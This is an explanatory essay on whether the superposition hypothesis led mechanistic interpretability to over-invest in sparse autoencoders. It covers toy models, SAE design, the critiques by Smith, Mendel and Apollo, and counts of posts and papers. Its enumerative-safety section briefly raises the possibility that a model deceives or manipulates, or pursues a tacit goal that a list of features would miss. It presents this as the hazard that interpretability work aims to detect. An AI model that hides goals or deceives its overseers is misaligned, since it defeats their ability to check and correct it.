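# Did the superposition story lead interpretability to over-invest in sparse autoencoders?

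## What are superposition and sparse autoencoders?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain how a neural network produces its outputs by examining the numbers inside it. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by letting the concepts overlap. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for separating those overlapping concepts. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known demonstration of the hypothesis, and work on SAEs spread from 2023. *Negative results for SAEs on downstream tasks and deprioritising SAE research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) reported that SAEs had done worse than a much simpler method on a practical task, and that the Google DeepMind team was cutting back its basic research on them. Researchers still disagree about whether the field had put too much into SAEs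 by then, and whether a persuasive account of superposition was the reason.

### Activation vectors, neurons and features

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers for it, called the activation vector. A list of 512 numbers can be treated as a point, or an arrow, in a space of 512 dimensions, and most of the argument about superposition concerns the geometry of these arrows. In many layers, each number is the output of one neuron, a unit that takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a simple non-linear function. The relevant function here is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

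Some neurons respond to one thing, such as the curve-detecting neurons that Elhage and colleagues point to in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier. Many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several different things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. We can't work out what a model is doing by listing which of its polysemantic neurons are active.

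Features are the things a network is supposed to represent, but the word has never had a settled definition. Elhage and colleagues considered three. A feature could be any function of the input, but then an arbitrary mixture of "cat" and "car" would count. It could be any property that humans understand, but that would exclude a chemical structure that nobody has yet described, which a network that predicts how proteins fold might rely on. They wrote with the third in mind, a property that a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron to, though they admitted that this was slightly circular. Without a settled definition, researchers have no agreed list of a language model's features to check the results of a feature-finding method against.

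Most of this research also assumes that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activation vectors, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. The weak form of the hypothesis covers many features, and the strong form covers all of them. If feature 1 is present with strength x₁ and feature 2 with strength x₂, the activation vector is x₁ times the first direction plus x₂ times the second. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen".

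### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks on artificial data, so that they knew the features because they had made them. The input is a list x of n numbers, one per feature. Each xᵢ is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. S therefore measures sparsity: at S = 0.9 a feature is active a tenth of the time. The network squeezes x into a shorter list h of m numbers and then tries to rebuild x from it:

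h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a matrix with one column per feature. Column Wᵢ is the direction that feature i gets in the smaller space, and the same directions serve to read the features back out. The list b holds one constant per feature, its bias. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the error

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

in which Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, so that mistakes on important features cost more.

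Without the ReLU the outcome is an old one. The network keeps the m most important features, gives each its own perpendicular direction and drops the rest. For that linear case Elhage and colleagues give the loss as roughly

L ~ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

The first sum shrinks as more features get a direction of full length. The second grows whenever two directions are not perpendicular, because an active feature then changes the value read for the other, which the paper calls interference. In a linear network, storing more features than there are dimensions never lowers the total of the two sums.

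When only one feature is active, ReLU removes any negative leak into the other features by setting it to zero. A negative bias can push a small positive leak below zero, so that ReLU removes it too. The paper opens with a network that has to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. On dense data, the network kept the two most important features. At 80 per cent sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90 per cent all five, as a pentagon.

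The pentagon is small enough to work through by hand. Give the five directions length 1 and space them 72 degrees apart. The overlap between two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.309 for neighbours and −0.809 for the other pairs. Set every bias to −0.309, just enough to cancel the leak between neighbours. With the named features at full strength, the five outputs are:

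| Active features | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, it reads 1 − 0.309 = 0.691, which is too low, but no other feature shows up. Neighbours such as 1 and 2 are read more accurately when both are active, because the leak from each cancels the bias on the other.

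When features 1 and 3 are present together, neither is recovered. Each pushes the other down to 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118, which ReLU turns into zero. Feature 2 is absent, but it lies between them and collects a leak from each, so its output is 0.309 + 0.309 − 0.309 = 0.309. A better way of reading h would not help, because directions 1 and 3 add up to an arrow of length 0.618 along direction 2, and feature 2 alone, at strength 0.618, produces the same arrow.

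So the scheme works only if such collisions are rare, as they are when features are sparse. If each feature is active a tenth of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together on about 8 per cent of inputs, compared with 81 per cent if each is active half of the time.

These round numbers are a simplification. In trained pentagons, the directions are longer than 1, which compensates for the low reading. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) derives a length of 1.170 and a bias of −0.282 in the limit of very high sparsity. With these values, a lone feature at full strength reads 1.09 and leaks 0.14 into each neighbour. When features 1 and 3 are both active, they still cancel each other and leave a false reading on feature 2.

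A two-dimensional example also makes the packing look more cramped than it is in higher dimensions. A space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. A layer with thousands of neurons could therefore hold a great many features with only slight interference between any two.

The pentagon also shows how a polysemantic neuron might arise. If direction 1 is drawn horizontally, all five features contribute to the horizontal coordinate of h. But polysemantic neurons can have other causes. Bricken and colleagues trained networks in which only one neuron could fire at a time, which rules out superposition, and some neurons still responded to several features. Elhage and colleagues themselves called it "very unclear" what carries over to real language models.

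### Sparse autoencoders

If a layer of a real model holds features in superposition, an analyst can record h but doesn't know the features' directions or how many there are. Elhage and colleagues proposed, as one remedy, searching for the directions after training. Mathematicians call this problem sparse coding or dictionary learning, and methods for it go back at least to the 1990s. A sparse autoencoder is a simple, approximate method for solving it.

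Researchers run the model over a large body of text, save the activation vectors from one layer and train a second, separate network to rebuild them. In the form that Bricken and colleagues used, with the letters changed to match the toy model, it consists of an encoder and a decoder:

z = ReLU(E(h − c) + a)

ĥ = Dz + c

E and D are matrices, and a and c are biases. The list z is usually much longer than h. Each of its entries is a latent, which has an activation (the number in z for the token at hand) and a direction (the matching column of D). The decoder rebuilds the activation vector by adding up the directions of the active latents, each scaled by its activation. Training reduces

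‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first part of the loss is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of all the latents' activations, multiplied by a constant λ, which penalises the SAE for using many latents at once. The SAE could reduce this penalty without using fewer latents by making the activations tiny and the directions very long, so designers fix each direction at length 1.

Bricken and colleagues applied this to a layer of 512 neurons. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 latents to 131,072, and the one they studied most closely had 4,096. They trained on 8 billion activation vectors. They had tried more sophisticated algorithms for dictionary learning but preferred the SAE because it can handle huge datasets and its encoder resembles a layer of the language model. That resemblance makes the SAE less likely to extract information that the model itself could not use.

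λ has to be chosen carefully. Conjecture's interim research report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022) tested SAEs on artificial activation vectors built from twice as many known directions as dimensions. The SAE recovered the true directions almost completely over a fairly wide middle range of λ. When λ was too low, it could rebuild the vectors well but still get the directions wrong. Nobody can run that check on a real model, because the true directions are unknown.

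The pentagon illustrates the difficulty. An SAE with five latents would succeed on it if the columns of D ended up 72 degrees apart, but it would still misrepresent features 1 and 3 when they are active together. Using the true pair to reconstruct their combined arrow incurs a penalty of 2λ, while latent 2 alone, at 0.618, reconstructs it equally well with a penalty of 0.618λ, so the training objective favors the false explanation. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that the objective rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and that recovering a specified structure is a separate goal. Much of the literature nevertheless calls latents "features". "Latent" is the safer word, because it takes experiments to find out whether a given latent matches anything the model uses.

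The penalty has the side effect of pulling all activations towards zero, so later designs changed or removed it. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes several, including TopK, which drops the penalty, keeps the K largest activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. The later designs kept the basic plan of encoder, decoder and long sparse list.

### Linear probes

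Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a linear probe requires someone to decide in advance what to look for. To detect harmful requests, for example, they collect requests labeled harmful or harmless. A standard classifier then learns one weight for each number in the activation vector. If the weighted sum exceeds a threshold, the probe classifies the request as harmful.

A probe on a layer of 512 neurons has 513 numbers to learn, while an SAE with 4,096 latents has about 4.2 million weights. Smith and colleagues described probes as "really good and cheap". But a probe needs labels, and it detects only the property that somebody thought to label. An SAE needs no labels and yields thousands of candidate concepts at once, though a person or another model must then work out what each latent responds to. Researchers can also combine the two by training a classifier on the latents z instead of the raw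 vector h. They can then compare it directly with a classifier trained on h, and Lamsiyah and colleagues argue that a fair comparison gives both classifiers the same information.

### From 2022 to 2026

Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and at Harvard published *Toy Models of Superposition* on 14 September 2022. Later that year, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge wrote the report for Conjecture, an AI safety company, and said that Anthropic's results on superposition had motivated their work. Their method succeeded on artificial data, but their findings on a small language model were incomplete. A replication, *Conjecture's sparse coding in toy models*, reproduced the success on artificial data and reported that the original method struggled on real models.

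In autumn 2023, two papers made the case for using sparse autoencoders on language models. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, came out in September, and Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* followed on 4 October. The Anthropic paper studied a single-layer transformer; transformers are the standard architecture for language models.

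Researchers quickly moved to larger models after that. Shu and colleagues recount that in 2024 Anthropic trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI trained them on GPT-4, both commercial models, while Google DeepMind trained them on its open model Gemma 2. By then, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had named scaling SAEs to larger models as one of its two main goals.

The reassessment of SAEs came in early 2025. In February, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs with simple baselines and reported shortcomings. On 26 March, Google DeepMind's team published its negative results. Research on SAEs continued, and an October 2026 survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues covers 138 studies of SAEs in language processing.

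## What did the toy model show, and what did readers infer from it?

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small networks, using features that they had made up themselves. The case for training sparse autoencoders on language models, in the hope of making those models safe, needs several further claims:

1. A small trained network can store more features than it has dimensions.
2. Language models do so too.
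3. Features are directions in activation space.
4. All of a model's computation runs through such directions.
5. People can interpret each direction on its own.
6. A sparse autoencoder will find the directions.
7. A complete list of features would allow developers to make a model safe.

Some of these claims could be true even if others are false. SAEs could fail to recover a language model's features even if the model is full of superposition, and they could find useful patterns even if the usual account of superposition is wrong.

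### Superposition in small networks and in language models

The claim about small networks is secure. In the simplest case, a network has one dimension for two equally important features. It can use the dimension for feature 1 and output a constant in place of feature 2, or it can use superposition and store both in opposite directions, W = [1, −1]. Suppose each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other. The first option has an expected error of p/3 − p²/4, the variance of the ignored feature. The second is exact unless both features are active. When both are active, each output is too low by the smaller of the two values, so the expected error is p²/3. The two errors are equal at p = 4/7. Superposition does better when features are rarer than that, and at p = 0.1 its error is about a ninth as large.

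Elhage and colleagues varied the sparsity and relative importance of the two features and found a similarly abrupt switch in trained networks, which they called a phase change. Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the basic experiments from an early draft, but the finer details were less consistent. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood reported that the conditions for superposition looked quite different with other activation functions. Tom McGrath of DeepMind found another solution for dense data, in which both features point the same way and the network confuses them. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) pointed out that the original experiments covered only networks with unlimited training data, and that real networks can also overfit.

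Elhage and colleagues suspected that language models also use superposition, partly because large models can produce facts about many little-known people, presumably more people than the models have neurons. The toy model also matched what researchers had seen in real neurons. In InceptionV1, for example, the share of polysemantic neurons rises in later layers, where the concepts are more specific and therefore rarer. This match is only suggestive, because polysemantic neurons can have other causes, and the paper leaves open whether a statistical test for superposition exists. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition itself to carry over to real models but were much less sure about the pentagons and other shapes.

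Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) provided more direct evidence in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*. They used superposition to explain a scaling law, the regular fall in a language model's prediction error as the model grows. They changed the toy model so that some features occur more often than others, and added a setting that pushes the network towards storing few features or many.

When the network stores few features, it keeps the most common ones and drops the rest, and the error depends on how often the dropped features occur. If the i-th most common feature occurs with frequency proportional to 1/i^α, with α above 1, the error falls roughly as 1/m^(α−1), where m is the number of dimensions. When the network stores all the features, the error comes from interference between them. Directions spread evenly through m dimensions have squared overlaps of about 1/m, so the error falls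 as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies.

Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and found that token frequencies follow the power law with α close to 1. The part of the error that depends on model size fell with width m as 1/m^(0.91 ± 0.04), so doubling the width removes nearly half of it. With α this close to 1, extra width would have brought almost no improvement if the models stored only the most common tokens.

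This is good evidence for superposition, but of a limited kind. The directions are the rows of the matrix that turns a model's last activation vector into a score for each possible next token. If a model represents more than fifty thousand tokens in a few thousand dimensions, their directions have to overlap, and random directions would also have squared overlaps of 1/m on average. Wider models in these families are also deeper, and Liu and colleagues only conjectured that the error from the middle layers shrinks at a similar rate. It remains open whether those layers pack abstract concepts together in the same way as tokens.

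### The strong feature hypothesis

The toy model can't test whether features are directions, because its designers built that assumption in. Elhage and colleagues defended the assumption on other grounds, including word embeddings and the way networks compute. Because a neuron computes a weighted sum, it needs only one step to pick out a feature stored as a direction, whereas a feature stored in a more complicated way would take several. The researchers suspected that models rarely use non-linear representations and asked for experiments to check.

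"Toy Models of Superposition" came closest to the claim about all computation with a network trained to calculate absolute values. Calculating them exactly takes two ReLU neurons per feature, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons can handle 20 features. The network had 40 neurons for 100 features. When the features were sparse enough, it computed useful approximations for more than 40 of them. From results like this one, the paper hypothesized that real networks are "in some sense noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". It left open whether absolute values are typical of what a network has to compute.

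The interpretability goal in *Toy Models of Superposition* was to find features that people could understand independently of one another. A reader could infer that each direction has a plain meaning, though the paper's working definition of a feature did not require one.

In August 2024 Lewis Smith, who worked on SAEs in Google DeepMind's interpretability team and was later a lead author of its negative results, published an essay about these middle steps. He considered the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis well supported. When some readers objected, he explained that he meant only that researchers can often find uncontroversial examples of a concept represented as a direction. He thought the strong form was far more speculative. Researchers had looked for directions and found many, but that doesn't show that nothing else matters.

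He then identified a separate premise, which he called the monosemanticity assumption, that each direction stands for something a person can understand in isolation. It is independent of the other two hypotheses, because a network could compute entirely with directions in superposition and still use many that we can't understand. The strong form leads to what Smith called the strong feature hypothesis only when combined with this assumption. Under that hypothesis, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model.

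His example against the monosemanticity assumption is a loop counter, a variable that tracks how many times a program has repeated a step. The counter is simple and does one job, but it corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. If a language model had such a counter, a researcher who looked up which texts activate it would probably make no sense of it, because understanding the counter requires understanding the loop.

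Smith had found similar evidence in small open models called Pythia. When he studied how they handle relative clauses, some SAE latents appeared to track whether a noun was singular or plural, but the texts that most strongly activated those latents suggested narrower meanings. Smith concluded that a direction's meaning depends on how the network uses it, which can differ between contexts. He also doubted that the world divides neatly into simple concepts. "Dog" might be one feature, a combination of features for breeds, or both.

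Smith argued against the strong form using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of tacit representation. Suppose we explain how someone picks a chess move by saying that they consult a chessboard in their head. We still have to explain how they pick a move on that inner board. If every explanation appeals to another inner representation, the explanations never end, so at some point there must be machinery that simply behaves in the right way. A network might tacitly represent how a knight moves through circuits that together produce legal knight moves, without any direction that stands for the rule.

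Smith's sharper example was AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, which searches through possible continuations. It may prefer move A to move B because a search 200 moves deep favoured A. The preference then comes from the search as a whole, and the reason for it may not be represented in any one place in the program. Similarly, many animals behave as if trying to maximise their surviving offspring, though nothing in them represents that goal. If a language model could pursue a goal in this way, a researcher might examine every direction without finding the goal. Smith said he would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model, so AlphaZero shows only that tacit representation is possible.

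Smith was unsure whether any individual researcher held the strong feature hypothesis firmly, but he argued that the field's methods relied on it and that a great deal depended on those methods. Researchers graded SAEs by how well people could explain each latent from the texts that activated it, which makes sense only if latents have meanings in isolation. They also proposed to list all of a model's features and check each for danger. Smith didn't think the position was a straw man, and he could read a July 2024 illustration by Chris Olah and colleagues only as a statement of it. Still, he inferred all this from how people worked and hadn't asked them what they believed. He did not conclude that they should abandon SAEs, which he thought probably needed only superposition and the weak form of the hypothesis.

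In the comments, one reader asked how anyone could tell a false strong hypothesis from a true one whose features people can't interpret. Smith answered that a structure that has a clear function in the model but doesn't fit the feature picture would be evidence against the hypothesis, though he admitted that defenders could always rescue it by loosening the definition of "feature". Another reader suggested that the ordinary non-linear layers of a language model were already such a structure, and Smith agreed that this was the most straightforward reading. He said the toy model had introduced the idea that even these layers might work on directions, with everything else as noise, and that the field should have been more suspicious of this idea. He thought the paper had excited people, and that SAEs then seemed almost magically to confirm it by finding interpretable latents.

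A third reader had tested steering on a large number of concepts and found that it worked poorly for many of them. The reader took this as weak evidence that the model doesn't represent those concepts as directions.

In a later review of his essay, Smith wrote that he should have been more confident and that the strong feature hypothesis is wrong. He also thought far fewer researchers held it by then, and that this change was mostly not due to his essay.

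### The circle of weekdays

In mid-2024, Jake Mendel of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research raised a different objection. He supposed that SAEs were perfect, meaning that they reconstructed every activation vector exactly and that each latent had an accurate description. He then asked whether someone else could use the descriptions to build an activation space that worked as well as the original. The superposition hypothesis implies that they could, by giving each feature a direction and keeping the directions nearly perpendicular, regardless of which feature got which direction.

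Mendel argued that this would fail because the placement of the directions carries information. His main evidence was a finding by Engels and colleagues that language models arrange the days of the week in order around a circle, and do the same with the months. If the seven days are evenly spaced, neighbours are 51.4 degrees apart, so a model can do calendar arithmetic by rotation, moving forward three days by turning three times that angle. If the days were assigned to arbitrary directions instead, the list of features would stay the same, but the rotation would no longer work.

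If the seven days of the week are evenly spaced around a circle, Monday and Tuesday are 51.4 degrees apart and overlap heavily, with a cosine similarity of 0.62. In the toy model such an overlap would be interference, but here it reflects the fact that the days are adjacent. Elhage and colleagues had noticed that features which tend to occur together affect each other's placement, and they listed dependent features among their open questions. But their account of superposition does not accommodate features arranged in order around a circle.

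Mendel rejected the idea of saving the explanation by including the SAE's decoder matrix, which contains every direction, because a huge matrix that nobody understands explains no more than the model's own weights do. One commenter suggested the more modest fix of describing the features together with the overlap between every pair. But the full set of overlaps determines the whole arrangement apart from a rotation, so it includes the structure that needs explaining.

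Mendel thought researchers might have to explain each circle and cluster separately, add a theory of geometry to superposition, or replace superposition altogether. He illustrated the last possibility with an imaginary space in which the distance between two sentences reflects the difference in their meaning. A sentence about blue boats lies near other sentences about boats and near sentences about blue things. A clustering method would find real "boat" and "blue" groups, though the space consists of distances and has no boat or blue component. If SAEs work somewhat like clustering, their interpretable latents are weaker evidence for superposition than they appear to be.

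One of the researchers who had found the circles described the search in a reply. The team grouped SAE latents with similar directions, rebuilt activation vectors from one group at a time and plotted the results. For GPT-2 small, they sorted the latents into 1,000 groups and plotted 500 of them. For Mistral 7B, a larger open model, they looked at about 2,000 groups, and only the weekdays and months were clearly interesting. The researcher wrote that "interesting geometry didn't seem ubiquitous", but allowed that the models, the SAEs or the method might have been too limited.

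That reply weakens the idea that circles are everywhere, but it does less to weaken Mendel's wider claim, because the team judged two-dimensional plots by eye and could easily have missed shapes in more dimensions. Mendel also had evidence that doesn't depend on circles. Two-dimensional maps of SAE directions show related latents close together, and when researchers train a larger SAE, one latent often splits into several similar ones with more specific meanings. The circles show that SAEs can help reveal structure that the superposition hypothesis doesn't predict.

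### From superposition to sparse autoencoders

Even if features are directions in superposition, an SAE is not necessarily the way to deal with them. Elhage and colleagues described three approaches: train models without superposition, search for the directions afterwards, or change the model slightly to make the search easier. They said the most important practical question was whether researchers could control superposition, for instance by penalising large activations during training. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some blocks of its neurons for each token, might also need less superposition.

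Searching afterwards doesn't affect the model's performance, but they expected it to be a major engineering challenge. For a large language model, it might require factoring a matrix with millions of rows and billions of columns into something a thousand or more times larger. They thought all three approaches looked very difficult for large models.

According to *Methodological disaster zone*, a text on a Stanford University site, an SAE needs to assume that networks store at least some of their features as directions that may overlap. This is a much weaker assumption than the strong feature hypothesis. But it does not guarantee that the SAE's latents are the right directions, as researchers at Apollo Research argued in January 2025 in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*.

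The post distinguishes features of the activations, which describe patterns in a layer's activation vectors, from features of the model, which are the quantities the model uses in its computation. An SAE trained on one layer gets only that layer's activation vectors as input, so it can find features of the activations and miss features of the model. The post gives four examples.

In the first, a model receives two numbers, x and y, and treats them as independent, but the pairs in the data all happen to lie on a complicated curve. Anyone who studies the activations will find the curve and may think it matters, even though the model doesn't use it. Real text is full of such patterns, and no model can use them all.

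The second example is a curve that winds through ten dimensions. An SAE might use 500 latents, each covering a short stretch of the curve. The model might instead use 100 directions that represent most of the curve coarsely and the parts that matter for its task finely. Both sets describe the activations, but few of the SAE's latents would match the model's directions.

The third is about combinations. Suppose a layer represents red and blue squares and circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. An SAE with four latents could learn red, blue, square and circle, but it could also learn the four combinations, and the training objective favours the combinations. If the directions for colour and shape are perpendicular and of length 1, the penalty for a red square is 2λ with separate "red" and "square" latents and only 1.41λ with a single "red square" latent. Smith had given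 a similar example with three colours and three shapes, where an SAE with room for nine latents could learn all nine combinations instead of the six underlying features.

Combinations aren't always sparser than separate features. If k colours and k shapes are active at once, the combinations need k² active latents and the separate features need only 2k, so the separate features are sparser when k is greater than 2. The Apollo researchers acknowledged this exception in the comments. They were arguing that the sparsest description isn't necessarily the one the model uses.

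The fourth example needs no unusual data. Ten neurons work together to approximate x², and the next layer uses only one weighted sum of their outputs, so only one direction in the ten-dimensional space matters. The other nine are by-products of the calculation, and an SAE can't distinguish them from the one that matters without information about the next layer. In a model with 40,000 neurons that computes 80,000 such functions in superposition, there would be by-products throughout the model. The latents for these by-products might even look interpretable, because each would be active when its function was in use.

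*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* separates some of the assumptions behind this. Even if each feature is a single number that a linear projection can recover from the activation vector, the vector need not be a sum of feature directions. The x² network meets both conditions, since the next layer recovers x² with a projection, but most of what its neurons output is something else, which an SAE also has to reconstruct.

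Commenters on the Apollo post raised two main objections. The first was that researchers can change a candidate feature and see whether the model's output changes, which would expose patterns the model doesn't use. The reply was that this test gives some evidence, but that a direction merely close to a true feature would also have an effect. The second objection was that knowing a model represents red squares would be valuable even if the model computes with red and square separately. An author answered that the same defence would work for the raw neurons, which also contain all the information but break it down in an unhelpful way.

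When a commenter suggested that the post had no knockdown argument, an author agreed and pointed to the "may" in the title. The post's examples are thought experiments, and how often real SAEs go wrong in these ways would have to be measured. Smith noted that if a model had a single true set of features, wide enough SAEs should converge on it, but he knew of no evidence that they did, even in toy models. The Apollo researchers recommended using information from several layers or from the weights. They thought transcoders, which relate a layer's input to its output, were a step in the right direction, though the basic versions have similar problems.

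All of these arguments are compatible with superposition, and the fourth example relies on it. The evidence from Liu and colleagues therefore gives little support to SAEs. It makes it more likely that a layer holds overlapping directions, but it doesn't show that optimizing for sparsity and reconstruction will find the right ones.

### Enumerative safety

The last claim explains why people who worried about AI safety cared so much about finding features. Elhage and colleagues wanted to show that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate anyone, which testing can't establish because nobody can test every situation. If researchers could list all of a model's features, they could make statements about everything the model computes, including dangers no one had thought to look for. The paper's contribution notes call this "enumerative safety" and credit the idea to Nelson Elhage and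 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

"Toy Models of Superposition" calls a full list of a model's features a promising tool, but a footnote explains why the list alone would not be enough. A model that understands the world has to represent deception, if only to follow a novel or a news report, so researchers shouldn't hope to find no deception feature at all. They would need to show something like "no deception feature takes part in these circuits", which requires knowing how the features interact.

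Smith's arguments are a stronger objection to this plan than to SAEs. A researcher can find some examples of worrying behaviour with an incomplete set of features. But guaranteeing that nothing dangerous is present requires every relevant part of the model to be explicit and interpretable, and a list of features would omit any goal that is only tacit in the model. By March 2025, Smith and his colleagues at Google DeepMind were also unsure whether models contain a set of "true concepts" for SAEs to find.

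Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, wrote in the discussion of DeepMind's negative results that many people, "maybe most", had been excited about SAEs because they saw them as a stepping stone to enumerative safety. He thought it was reasonable for those people to feel that SAEs had fallen short. This is one participant's impression, formed only during the exchange, but it fits what Smith had inferred from the field's methods.

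Marks had never shared the hope. He saw SAEs as a kind of elaborate clustering, loosely connected to the model's internal mechanisms, and he doubted that exhaustive, exact interpretability would be much more useful than approximate interpretability. He argued that if interpretability was ever going to be useful, rough versions should be useful already.

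## How much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders, and did the story bring it there?

Marks's "many people" is hard to quantify. No laboratory seems to have published how many researchers it had working on SAEs or what the work cost, so any figure would be a guess. The available measures are indirect: team goals, participants' recollections, forum posts and conference papers.

### Teams and testimony

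Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2024) estimated that mechanistic interpretability had perhaps 50 full-time positions. Anthropic's own team had 17 people, ten of them hired during 2023. Its main groups worked on dictionary learning, attention and circuits, but the update gives no headcount for dictionary learning alone. Google DeepMind's interpretability team was more focused on SAEs. Its two main goals that month were to scale them to larger models and to do more basic science on them.

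People close to the work describe the period the same way. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote DeepMind's negative results, called SAEs "a big focus" of recent research in the abstract for his NeurIPS talk, *Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels, whom Nanda had mentored, wrote in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025) that SAEs had been the field's "hot topic" for a year and a half.

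Alice Rigg skimmed about 4,000 titles of papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference, and made a spreadsheet of those that looked relevant to interpretability. Of the first 97 titles in it, 17 name SAEs, which gives a rough idea of their share of the research. Rigg's search terms included "sparse" and "sae", which inflates that share, though the spreadsheet also contains a few papers that Rigg marked as not being about interpretability. According to the comments, one paper just missed a higher score because "circuit analysis is so 2023", which gives some sense of what was in fashion.

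### Posts and papers

LessWrong is a forum where many AI safety researchers publish early results, and LessWrong's *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* is its index of posts on the subject. Sorted by date, 170 of those posts fall as follows:

| Year | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2023 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| 2024 | 17 | 22 | 38 | 23 |
| 2025 | 17 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
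| 2026 | 6 | 3 (to 21 April) | – | – |

Posting peaked in the summer of 2024 and had fallen by more than half by the first quarter of 2025. DeepMind's team published its negative results only on 26 March, at the end of that quarter, so the announcement can't have started the decline, although posting kept falling afterwards. The figures are noisy because the index mixes research reports with tutorials, questions and the occasional unrelated post, such as one arguing that language models are probably not conscious. The index also covers only one community, and a researcher who stopped posting there may have moved on to writing conference papers.

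The papers show a different pattern. Of the 138 studies that Lamsiyah and colleagues included in their survey, 1 dates from 2023, 18 from 2024, 53 from 2025 and 66 from 2026, up to 12 October. They warn against reading these counts as a growth curve. They chose the studies for a review of language processing and dated each by its final version, so a 2024 preprint that appeared at a conference in 2025 counts towards 2025. Some of the growth after March 2025 must be work started earlier, but that lag can hardly explain all 66 studies in 2026.

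Most of the increase in the survey's count from 2025 to 2026 came from speech and multimodal research, which deals with images or sound as well as text and rose from 1 study to 11. Without it, the totals are close to flat, at 52 and 55, though the 2026 figure is missing more than two months. At ICML 2026, Peng, Movva and colleagues still wrote of "significant excitement" about SAEs, alongside growing scepticism, in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. SAE research therefore continued after DeepMind changed course, even as activity fell on the forum where much of it had started.

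Part of the rise also reflects the growth of mechanistic interpretability as a whole. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reports that a search for "mechanistic interpretability" in the Web of Science, a database of academic publications, returned 3 publications for 2022, 9 for 2023 and 23 for 2024. Over the same years, publications on explainable AI, the broader academic field, rose from 934 to 1,963. In *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) sorted the papers of five leading AI conferences by topic and found 100 on mechanistic interpretability in 2025, about half a per cent of the 19,800 papers those conferences accepted that year. Even though SAEs drew much of the attention within mechanistic interpretability, they were therefore a very small part of AI research as a whole.

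### What the toy model contributed

What the earliest SAE researchers wrote suggests that the superposition story helped bring the field to SAEs. Conjecture's team named Anthropic's work on superposition as its motivation. Bricken and colleagues described several interim reports on SAEs, including Conjecture's, as independent responses to *Toy Models of Superposition*, and presented their own paper as a continuation of it.

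The toy model also shaped the method. Bricken and colleagues derived both the large dictionary and the demand for sparsity from the superposition hypothesis.

But the toy model results didn't favor SAEs over the other remedies. After 2022, Anthropic's team tried all three approaches that Elhage and colleagues had listed. The team had thought it might be possible to train models without superposition, with some loss of performance, and that this would be the cleanest solution for later analysis. It gave up on the idea after finding that neurons stayed polysemantic even when only one could fire at a time.

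Bricken and colleagues explain why with a small example. A model has one neuron, which either fires or stays silent. The data contain four equally common features, A to D, which never occur together, and each calls for a different next token. Suppose the neuron fires only for A. The model then predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and guesses among three tokens otherwise, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. The model does better with the polysemantic neuron, although nothing is in superposition. The superposition story gave the team the problem to solve, but the team chose SAEs after about a year of experiments, because of results like this one and the overfitting it saw in standard dictionary learning.

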